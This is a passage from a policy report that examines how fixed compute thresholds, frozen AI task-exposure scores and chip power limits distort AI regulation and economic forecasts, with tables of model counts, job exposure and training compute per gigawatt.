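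*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of the lower estimates, all between 3- and 4-fold a year. Their agreement is weak evidence about any one quantity, because they estimate different things. One measures pre-training, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress*, is based on the prices of running finished models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps explain how low and high figures can both be right. Over the period it covers, the computation used for frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods available to every developer improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the computation needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others for the same result. So the minimum computation needed for an old capability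 can fall very quickly while most developers still need far more.

Small projects may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gain it can account for depends on the size of the training run. Ho is cautious about this finding because the experiments were tiny and did not test better training data, which Ho considers a major source of progress.

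For catch-up, a factor of around 10 a year is a sensible central guess and 3 a cautious one. Lawmakers don't need to settle which is right, because even at 3 a year, a threshold is wrong by a factor of ten after about two years. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force.

### Ever more ordinary models above the line

A fixed threshold also fails by covering too many training runs over time. As budgets grow and chips improve, runs that were exceptional when lawmakers chose the number become routine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

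Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They began with the total computation available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3 and a more detailed projection of 3.4. They assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training publicly released models. They divided this training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much computation in total. They then drew individual models from each size class until its share ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including how much of the total the largest training run takes.

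| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals of released models worldwide, so not all of them fall under EU law. If the threshold moved to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year.

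Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. This result is less impressive because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some intervals were very wide. For the number of models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128.

Counts made since the forecast are a better test. Epoch AI's public list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might be. The forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, so 33 by mid-2025 is almost exactly on its path. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the list gives figures for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 (the latter figure is speculative), slightly fewer than forecast. This check covers only about half a year, and the list and the forecast draw on the same database. Many entries are also guesses. When a developer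 publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is based on investment in the largest training run and the number of competitors near it. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by 2030. Even if investment stalls, the count rises to 61 by 2030, and in an investment boom it reaches 528.

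The companies above the threshold will also change. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost about $1.6 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups can afford. Most of those 165 models will be far behind the frontier by then.

### More capability below the line

Developers can also raise a model's capability without adding much to its official training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much computation several common techniques save.

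Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Heim and Koessler found that it typically added about 1% to the computation, and 14% in the largest ordinary case, so they advised regulators to count only pre-training. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Their advice holds up poorly now that developers put much more effort into teaching models to reason after pre-training. The EU rule is better here because it counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

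Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to count. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation, according to Ho. Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators should allow for the possibility that reusing an existing model cuts computation by up to about tenfold. They note that neither the AI Act nor the former US order made clear what happens when the teacher is itself below the threshold. Enlarging an existing model instead of training a new one also saves 20% to 76% of the computation.

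The biggest gap in such a rule is inference compute. A user can have a model reason for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training could then need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU limit. In mathematics and programming, still more inference can cut the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could be cheap for someone who needs one very good answer, such as a way into a bank's network.

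*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the rules now in place and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes both training and inference compute. But adding inference compute would remove much of the simplicity that made the threshold attractive. Training compute is a single number that a developer knows before release, whereas inference compute depends on what each customer later decides to spend.

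Most developers use these techniques to build better and cheaper products, not to escape regulation, so a ban on evasion would do little to close the gap.

### Speed limits on exported chips

US export rules for hardware had a similar problem, and it appeared sooner. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two fixed limits, one on processing speed and one on the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed, cut its data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It adapted its newer H100 in the same way.

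The department revised the rule in October 2023. It replaced the data-rate test with tests of total processing performance and performance relative to the chip's area, which caught both redesigned chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of fast memory. That makes it poor for training but good for inference, which the new limit, like the training thresholds, did not account for.

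Officials have since changed course more than once. They began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed the requirement within months. In January 2026, the department began case-by-case review of exports of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is well above the 2023 limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says the controls still define restricted chips by performance. It adds that the controls assume abilities nobody has yet built into them, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale, or stopping buyers from combining many slower chips or renting fast ones through the cloud.

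Training thresholds are harder to dodge on purpose than chip limits. A company can design a product to fit just under a published chip limit within months, but a developer who trains with less computation, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. Training thresholds instead go out of date mainly because everyone's methods improve.

### Is "only a first filter" a good enough reply?

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI company Cohere, summarises the best-known critique, by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab. Hooker's first objection is that capability depends on data, later training and design as well as computation. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. This example is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters,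 so a small model can still take a great deal of computation. The second objection is that risk depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on its capability. Cohere adds that regulators have no standard way to count operations, and that developers may work on staying under the threshold instead of on safety.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball argues that banking law can use size as a trigger because banks want to grow, whereas computation is a cost for AI companies and a threshold gives them one more reason to use less. Ball also sees no good way to update the threshold. If regulators raise it to keep pace with the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without supervision, but if they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

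Heim and Koessler reply that critics expect too much of a compute threshold. They want to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. Other regulators use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full study, and EU law requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it triggers should be.

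If testing is cheap, it matters little that some models above the line are harmless, because a false alarm wastes only a little money. The lack of a standard for counting computation also does little damage, because a twofold discrepancy is small when the largest runs grow fivefold a year. Ball's point about incentives matters less at the frontier too. Leading developers do cut waste, but they have put the savings into even larger runs, so their best models have stayed above the line.

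The growing number of models over the threshold is a more serious problem. The EU requires developers to reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security, as well as to notify. By Heim and Koessler's own principle, these are heavy duties to base on a crude measure, and doing so becomes harder to justify as the number of models rises from about 20 to 165. The Commission can amend the threshold, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

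The strongest objection to a compute threshold is that it misses dangerous models below it. Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody runs those tests on models below it. Falling training requirements, distillation and heavy use of inference all increase the number of dangerous models that the threshold misses. The Commission can reduce this problem by classifying models under 10²⁵ FLOP as systemic risks, but somebody has to notice them first.

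How a training-compute threshold should change depends on its purpose. If regulators want to examine the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do, training compute works well as a filter, and they should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If they want to catch every model that could, say, help a novice build a biological weapon, they have to lower it as the compute needed for that capability falls. At a tenfold fall each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁰ in five years, or about four days on one A100.

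## What goes wrong when job and growth estimates freeze what AI can do?

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and growth often assume that AI's capabilities are fixed. This assumption is harder to see than a compute threshold, which is a number anyone can look up, because it is built into one of the forecast's inputs, a rating of what AI could do at the time of the rating.

### From a list of tasks to a share of jobs

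A task-exposure study splits each occupation into tasks, rates whether AI could speed up each one, and adds up the ratings. The best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), used O\*NET, a US government database that then listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 separately sorted the work into three classes. E1, or direct exposure, meant a chatbot alone could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. E2 meant that halving the time would take extra software built around the language model. Everything else was E0.

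Their main measure counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half, and gives core tasks twice the weight of minor ones. An invented job with four core tasks and two minor ones would have ten points of weight. If one core and one minor task are E1, two core tasks are E2 and the rest are E0, exposure is 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5. Ignoring E2 would give 0.3, and counting it in full would give 0.7.

About 80% of US workers were in jobs where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% were in jobs where at least half were. Most of this exposure depended on software that developers had yet to build. A language model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, but added software raised that to between 47% and 56%.

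Raters using the rubric had to assume models like those available through ChatGPT, which at the time of labelling included the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about timing, and warned that a measure of what is feasible now "necessarily will miss" the evolving potential. Later users of the scores have often left out this warning. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace the use of the 2023 scores in policy-oriented studies published as late as 2026.

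Old scores are fine for some purposes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses them to follow the same kinds of work over time, which requires a fixed measure. But using the 2023 scores to decide which jobs AI will affect in 2030 is a problem.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In May 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the scores to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result that connects savings on particular tasks to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

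**productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the first input to two studies. Eloundou and colleagues supplied the estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and a second group estimated that automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Acemoglu's result was a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average saving of a little over 14%:

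0.20 × 0.23 × 0.143 ≈ 0.0066

That is less than 0.07% a year. The table below changes the inputs one at a time, keeping each earlier change. The 50% figure for exposed tasks is within the 2023 study's range for AI with added software. The other changes are illustrative.

| Case | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 14.3% | 0.66% |
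| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 14.3% | 1.65% |
| Automation pays more often | 50% | 50% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Saving doubles | 50% | 50% | 28.7% | 7.2% |

The last result is eleven times the first. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the bottom row is only a rough guide, but none of the rows depends on AI doing anything very exotic. The share worth automating also contains a fixed-ratio assumption, though whether automation is profitable depends on the price of AI, which keeps falling.

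Acemoglu's estimate uses measurements that existed at the time and holds "so long as" AI works through savings on individual tasks. Acemoglu did not claim that AI would stop improving. He argued that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and that later gains would have to come from harder ones, so even 0.66% might be too high. METR's finding that models are weaker at work requiring judgment supports this argument. But the estimate includes no upward correction for tasks that AI could not do in 2024 and can do now. The critic objects more broadly that Acemoglu promises an account of AI's whole macroeconomic effect and then leaves out the most important channels. Anyone who quotes 0.66% as a forecast for 2034 is therefore assuming that AI capability stays fixed, which the formula doesn't require.

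### What happened when researchers rated the tasks again

Newer exposure ratings are not consistently higher than older ones, even though AI has improved. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 rubric to O\*NET tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 as raters. The three models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and their average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. GPT-4's average in 2023 was about 0.35, near the middle of that range. The three newer models came out within months of one another, so the 3.6-fold spread is very unlikely to reflect a change in what AI can do. Lund and colleagues point out that the raters disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix physical with mental work.

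Raters can agree much better on a different question, whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rates tasks on this question, and the scores from three newer models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. This is encouraging, although models trained on similar text may share their mistakes.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) make the most careful attempt at an update in *Who Counts as Exposed?* They had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The new rubric assumes a 2026 agent that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. Each model also received news and research passages about the task and had to identify which part of it takes the most time. One version of the index averages the seven ratings, and the other weights them to match recorded use of Anthropic's Claude.

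The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations with exposure above 0.5. That number depends heavily on how much a task counts toward exposure if AI would need extra software, deeper integration or vision to speed it up.

| Credit for such tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 average | 2026, weighted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
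| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

When only direct exposure counts, the number of exposed workers has risen since 2023, by more than half or to two and a half times the old figure. When tasks that need something extra also get full credit, the number has fallen by over a third. Mouchel and colleagues found that the new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in that class, compared with 41% in 2023. Part of the shift may be real, since an agent with a browser can now do alone some work that once needed custom software. But the researchers changed the rubric, the raters and the evidence together, so they can't isolate the effect of better AI. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, which could reflect better AI, but the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, even though AI certainly did not get worse at transcribing speech in those three years.

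Testing AI on actual work avoids much of this. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that Lund and colleagues describe, the best agents completed only 2.5% of real remote-work projects acceptably. Yet *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites another test from that year in which AI matched or beat up to 47% of professionals on a predefined set of tasks. Both results are more than a year old, and they differ so widely partly because the tests count different things as a task. Still, testers can give each new model the same projects with the same pass mark, so a later rise would be some evidence that AI had improved.

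A measure based on usage data can still depend on the 2023 snapshot. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which matches work-related Claude queries from August and November 2025 to almost 18,000 O\*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues noticed that the measure gives zero to every task that the 2023 study rated as unexposed, however often people now use Claude for it.

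### Retraining, income support and tax

Suppose a government offers $10,000 of retraining to every worker in an occupation with an AI exposure score above 0.5. If the 2023 scores give half credit to tasks that AI can help with only through extra software, the program would cost $362 billion. With no credit for those tasks it would cost $55 billion, and with full credit $741 billion. The choice of credit affects the total far more than the amount per worker, though officials would probably argue about the amount.

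The same choices determine who gets help. Mouchel and colleagues found that switching from the 2023 scores to the 2026 index weighted to Claude use reduced the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers above the 0.5 line from 4.7% to 0.5%. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rose from 34% to 38%. A retraining scheme with that cut-off would almost stop serving low-paid workers, mostly because of the change in index.

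Manning and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Lund and colleagues review, offer a more sensible approach than targeting by exposure alone. They would direct retraining and other transition support to workers who are both highly exposed and less able to cope with losing their jobs, based on savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move. They found that highly exposed workers are often financially secure and well connected, so a scheme based only on exposure would spend much of its money on people who need it least. But their proposal builds on the 2023 scores, so it can miss vulnerable workers whose jobs AI has since learned to do.

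Combining several exposure scores also helps. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues (2025) found individual exposure measures only weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated. No single measure predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. The combination would still need regular updating.

Income support and taxation depend more on growth estimates. For a rough example, suppose an economy of $30 trillion with 270 million adults taxes a quarter of the extra output from AI. At the end of the decade, the tax would fund about $180 a year for each adult if productivity rises by 0.66%, or about $2,000 if it rises by 7.2%. A finance ministry that took the lower figure from a 2024 snapshot might dismiss the tax as pointless, while one that took the higher figure might promise more than the tax ever raises.

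### Does slow adoption make a snapshot safe?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the best reason to worry less about estimates that hold AI capability fixed. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (useful products), adoption (the decision to use those products) and diffusion (the spread of adoption through society). Economic effects come only after all four, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

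Electricity is their main historical case. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor. The gains came after they redesigned buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Where errors could be dangerous, checking for them adds further delay. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used doctors' antibiotic prescriptions as a clue.

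Counting users also exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Two years later, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) still found adoption "widespread but shallow" in a national survey. Workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure scores explain some of the variation in use but leave much of it unexplained.

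These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. People doing nearly the same work have access to much the same models, so differences in AI capability don't explain why some use it and others don't. The figures also show how AI's effects could grow quickly without any new capability, if the other workers started using it as their colleagues do. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the economic effect would keep growing even if AI development stopped.

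Slow adoption justifies treating AI capability as fixed only in short forecasts, though. Suppose firms take five years to put a new capability to use. A three-year forecast can then ignore later models, but a ten-year forecast, such as Acemoglu's, has to include everything AI learns to do in the first five years. It could ignore later models only if adoption took as long as the forecast period. Electrification did take that long, but it required new factories, and a software update does not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced, so their argument that its effects will be gradual does not support using a fixed list of jobs.

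Critics doubt that the gradual start will last. *AI is not normal technology*, on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be slow at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life* examines the claim that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use, and how long each wave would take. It mentions the counterargument that developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, almost entirely in the lab.

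In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that social effects are hard to predict even from current capabilities. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. Updating a forecast's assumptions about what AI can do would therefore fix only some of its problems.

### Software, where adoption was fast

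Programming is a good test because agents are strong at it, programmers adopted them quickly, and few regulations restrict their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reviewed the evidence in June in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Among 100,000 developers on GitHub, agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that people take responsibility for. AI has mostly sped up the building.

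A little arithmetic shows why the overall gain can be so small. If a share *s* of the work becomes eight times faster and the rest stays the same, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/8)

A 30% gain fits an *s* of about 26%. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so 26% is quite plausible.

But *s* reflects what AI can do at one point in time. If agents became equally good at testing, debugging and some of the planning, and *s* rose to 60%, output would rise by about 110%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI won't remove the human parts. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and people move on to decisions that still give their firm an advantage. Firms and governments can also choose to keep humans accountable for what they release. The accountability argument is strong because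 it rests on law and custom. Their other reason for expecting careful human checking, that "today's AI is so unreliable", holds only while AI stays unreliable.

The employment figures are milder than many predictions. Federal Reserve economists, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that the number of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than without AI. The study leaves out the self-employed, so some of the apparent shortfall may be engineers who started businesses.

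Slower hiring mainly affects people looking for a first job. Using payroll records up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The fall was concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting it. AI may not be the whole cause, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports that such jobs were already getting worse. For the economy as a whole, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

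Figures in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay count against their view that AI's effects have to wait for adoption. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of it. Some of those executives may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to doing this when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes. The other executives who cut jobs in anticipation of AI were acting on a forecast, so a bad estimate of what AI can do may put people out of work before their employers adopt it.

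## How do chip speed and electrical power limit computation?

A forecast that assumes AI capability will grow needs to explain what could slow that growth. The most basic constraint is how much arithmetic chips can do with the electricity they get. That depends on both the fixed laws of physics and design choices that change every year or two.

### What sets a chip's throughput

An AI chip's throughput is the amount of work it does per second. Most of that work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and much of the chip consists of small circuits that do this. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips.) The H100's maximum throughput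 is 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or roughly 10¹⁵, which is about 540,000 per tick.

A number's precision is how many bits the chip uses to store it. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and need much smaller circuits. In a simple design, the size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues estimate about 300 transistors for multiplying 4-bit numbers and 4,800 for 16-bit ones. AI models work well despite rounding errors, and developers have been moving from 16 bits to 8 and, for some work, to 4. The H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit rate.

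Arithmetic circuits sit idle when they have no numbers to work on. An H100's main memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, and its processor can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add steps a second at 8 bits (each step counts as two FLOP). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the processor has to do about 299 steps for every byte moved to stay busy. Training can reach this ratio because it multiplies large grids of numbers and uses each number in many multiplications. On an H100, two square grids have to be about 896 numbers on a side before the arithmetic takes as long as the loading.

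Developers also have to spread a large model over many chips, which then constantly exchange results over links much slower than memory. Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, comes in racks of 72. According to Nvidia, each chip's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes a second, its links within the rack carry 3 trillion, and its connection to the wider network carries 0.45 trillion.

### Why chips do less than their maximum

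Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum throughput that a real workload achieves. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. In that time the chips could have done about 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits. They actually did 4 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 40%.

Some of the loss comes from chips waiting for one another. Developers often put successive layers of a model on different groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line, and cut each batch of training text into pieces that pass down the line. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece arrives. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, the share of time the chips spend idle is:

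(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

With 16 groups and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48% of the time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces this to 19%, but smaller pieces mean smaller grids, so the chips spend longer waiting for memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that fills the idle time with work that can be done later, but it needs about twice the memory. Breakdowns also waste time. In an example from Nvidia, failures, restarts and saving copies of the work in progress used up 10% of a site's power.

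Utilisation can be far lower when a model writes text. A model can process a prompt all at once, but it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the model's weights from memory again, as *A3C3* (2026) explains. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 takes about 15 milliseconds to load them and about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. With a single user, the chip could produce at most 67 tokens a second. Its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling its FLOP per second would make almost no difference to its output speed.

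Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because loading the weights once then produces a token for every user. But the chip must also store and reread intermediate results for each conversation, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these can take up as much memory as the model. Writing still demands far more of memory than reading does. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that, for the Qwen3 model, writing moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as reading.

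Reasoning models add to the problem by writing many more tokens for each question. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls today's high-FLOP chips a mismatch for this work and recommends improving memory and networks instead. Rubin, however, widens the gap between arithmetic and memory speed at 8 bits. Its arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as the H100's, but its memory is only 5.7 times as fast, so it needs about 456 arithmetic steps per byte from memory to stay busy.

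FLOP per second is therefore a poor guide to how much AI a data centre can run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What one gigawatt can train

A power budget is the electrical power available to a chip, a data centre or the whole industry. It converts into training compute as follows:

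training compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × maximum FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Assume 1.4 kW once its share of the server and cooling is included, so that one gigawatt runs about 714,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, 100 days of training gives:

714,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about five times the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. A gigawatt data centre is also realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* rates the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, about twice the number in this example.

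The 1.4 kW figure is somewhat low. Epoch AI allows 1.7 kW at peak demand, which would cut the result to 2.0 × 10²⁷. For data centres with a more recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates that servers need 1.53 times the power of their AI chips. Switches and other computing equipment raise the total by 14%, and cooling and electrical losses raise it by another 40%. These factors multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips get about 41% of the electricity.

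Nvidia says 100 megawatts can power 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. The table repeats the calculation with the same utilisation and duration.

| Chip and precision | Chips per gigawatt | Maximum FLOP per second | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 714,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| H100, 8-bit | 714,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 400,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
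| Rubin, 8-bit | 400,000 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 400,000 | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |

A gigawatt powers almost 20 times as many operations in the last row as in the first. Only a factor of 2.2 comes from more efficient 16-bit arithmetic. The remaining factor of 8.75 comes from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit operations. A 4-bit operation is worth less than a 16-bit one, since developers may have to keep some steps of training at higher precision.

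The Rubin figures are probably too high for training. Nvidia's 40,000 chips depend on software that moves power between chips and holds many of them below their limits. Nvidia says the software lets the same power supply run up to 40% more chips, but mainly for inference, because training leaves less power to spare. Without the extra chips, each Rubin would need about 3.5 kW, and the 8-bit result would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁸. A lower estimate uses the chip's power rating, which is 2.3 kW according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44, a gigawatt would run about 178,000 chips and do 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations.

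Even on the harsher estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin chips working at 8 bits would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two hours. It would pass 10²⁶, the threshold in the revoked US order, within a day.

But companies rarely give a whole site to one training run for 100 days. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training run takes less than a quarter of the computing used for research at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models use most of the rest.

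### Better chips and shorter numbers

Epoch AI found that the best machine-learning chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their operations per watt about every two years (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). For the chips that developers used in training between 2010 and 2024, Epoch AI found slower growth of 28% a year. By comparison, the efficiency of computers doubled every year and a half between 1946 and 2000.

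Comparing the H100 with Rubin at each precision gives a rough idea of how much of the recent gain comes from better chips. The figures use the chips' power ratings, 700 watts for the H100 and 2,300 watts for Rubin, and exclude servers and cooling.

| Precision | H100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2× |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 7.6 | 2.7× |
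| 4-bit | no 4-bit mode | 15.2 | 5.3× over the H100 at 8 bits |

The 16-bit row understates progress because Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for shorter number formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's throughput but more than quadruples Rubin's. The 8-bit row is a fairer measure of how much the chips improved. It shows growth of 28% a year over the roughly four years between the two chips, the same as Epoch AI's longer trend. A developer who also switched from 8 bits to 4 would see growth of 52% a year.

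The extra growth from lower precision cannot last, because only two halvings separate 4-bit numbers from single bits, and accuracy may suffer well before then. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for training in 2030 counted the switch from 16 bits to 8 as a single doubling of efficiency, alongside a fourfold gain from better chips. Forecasters who extend the trend in FLOP per watt assume a fixed rate of growth, but part of that growth comes from cuts in precision that will soon run out.

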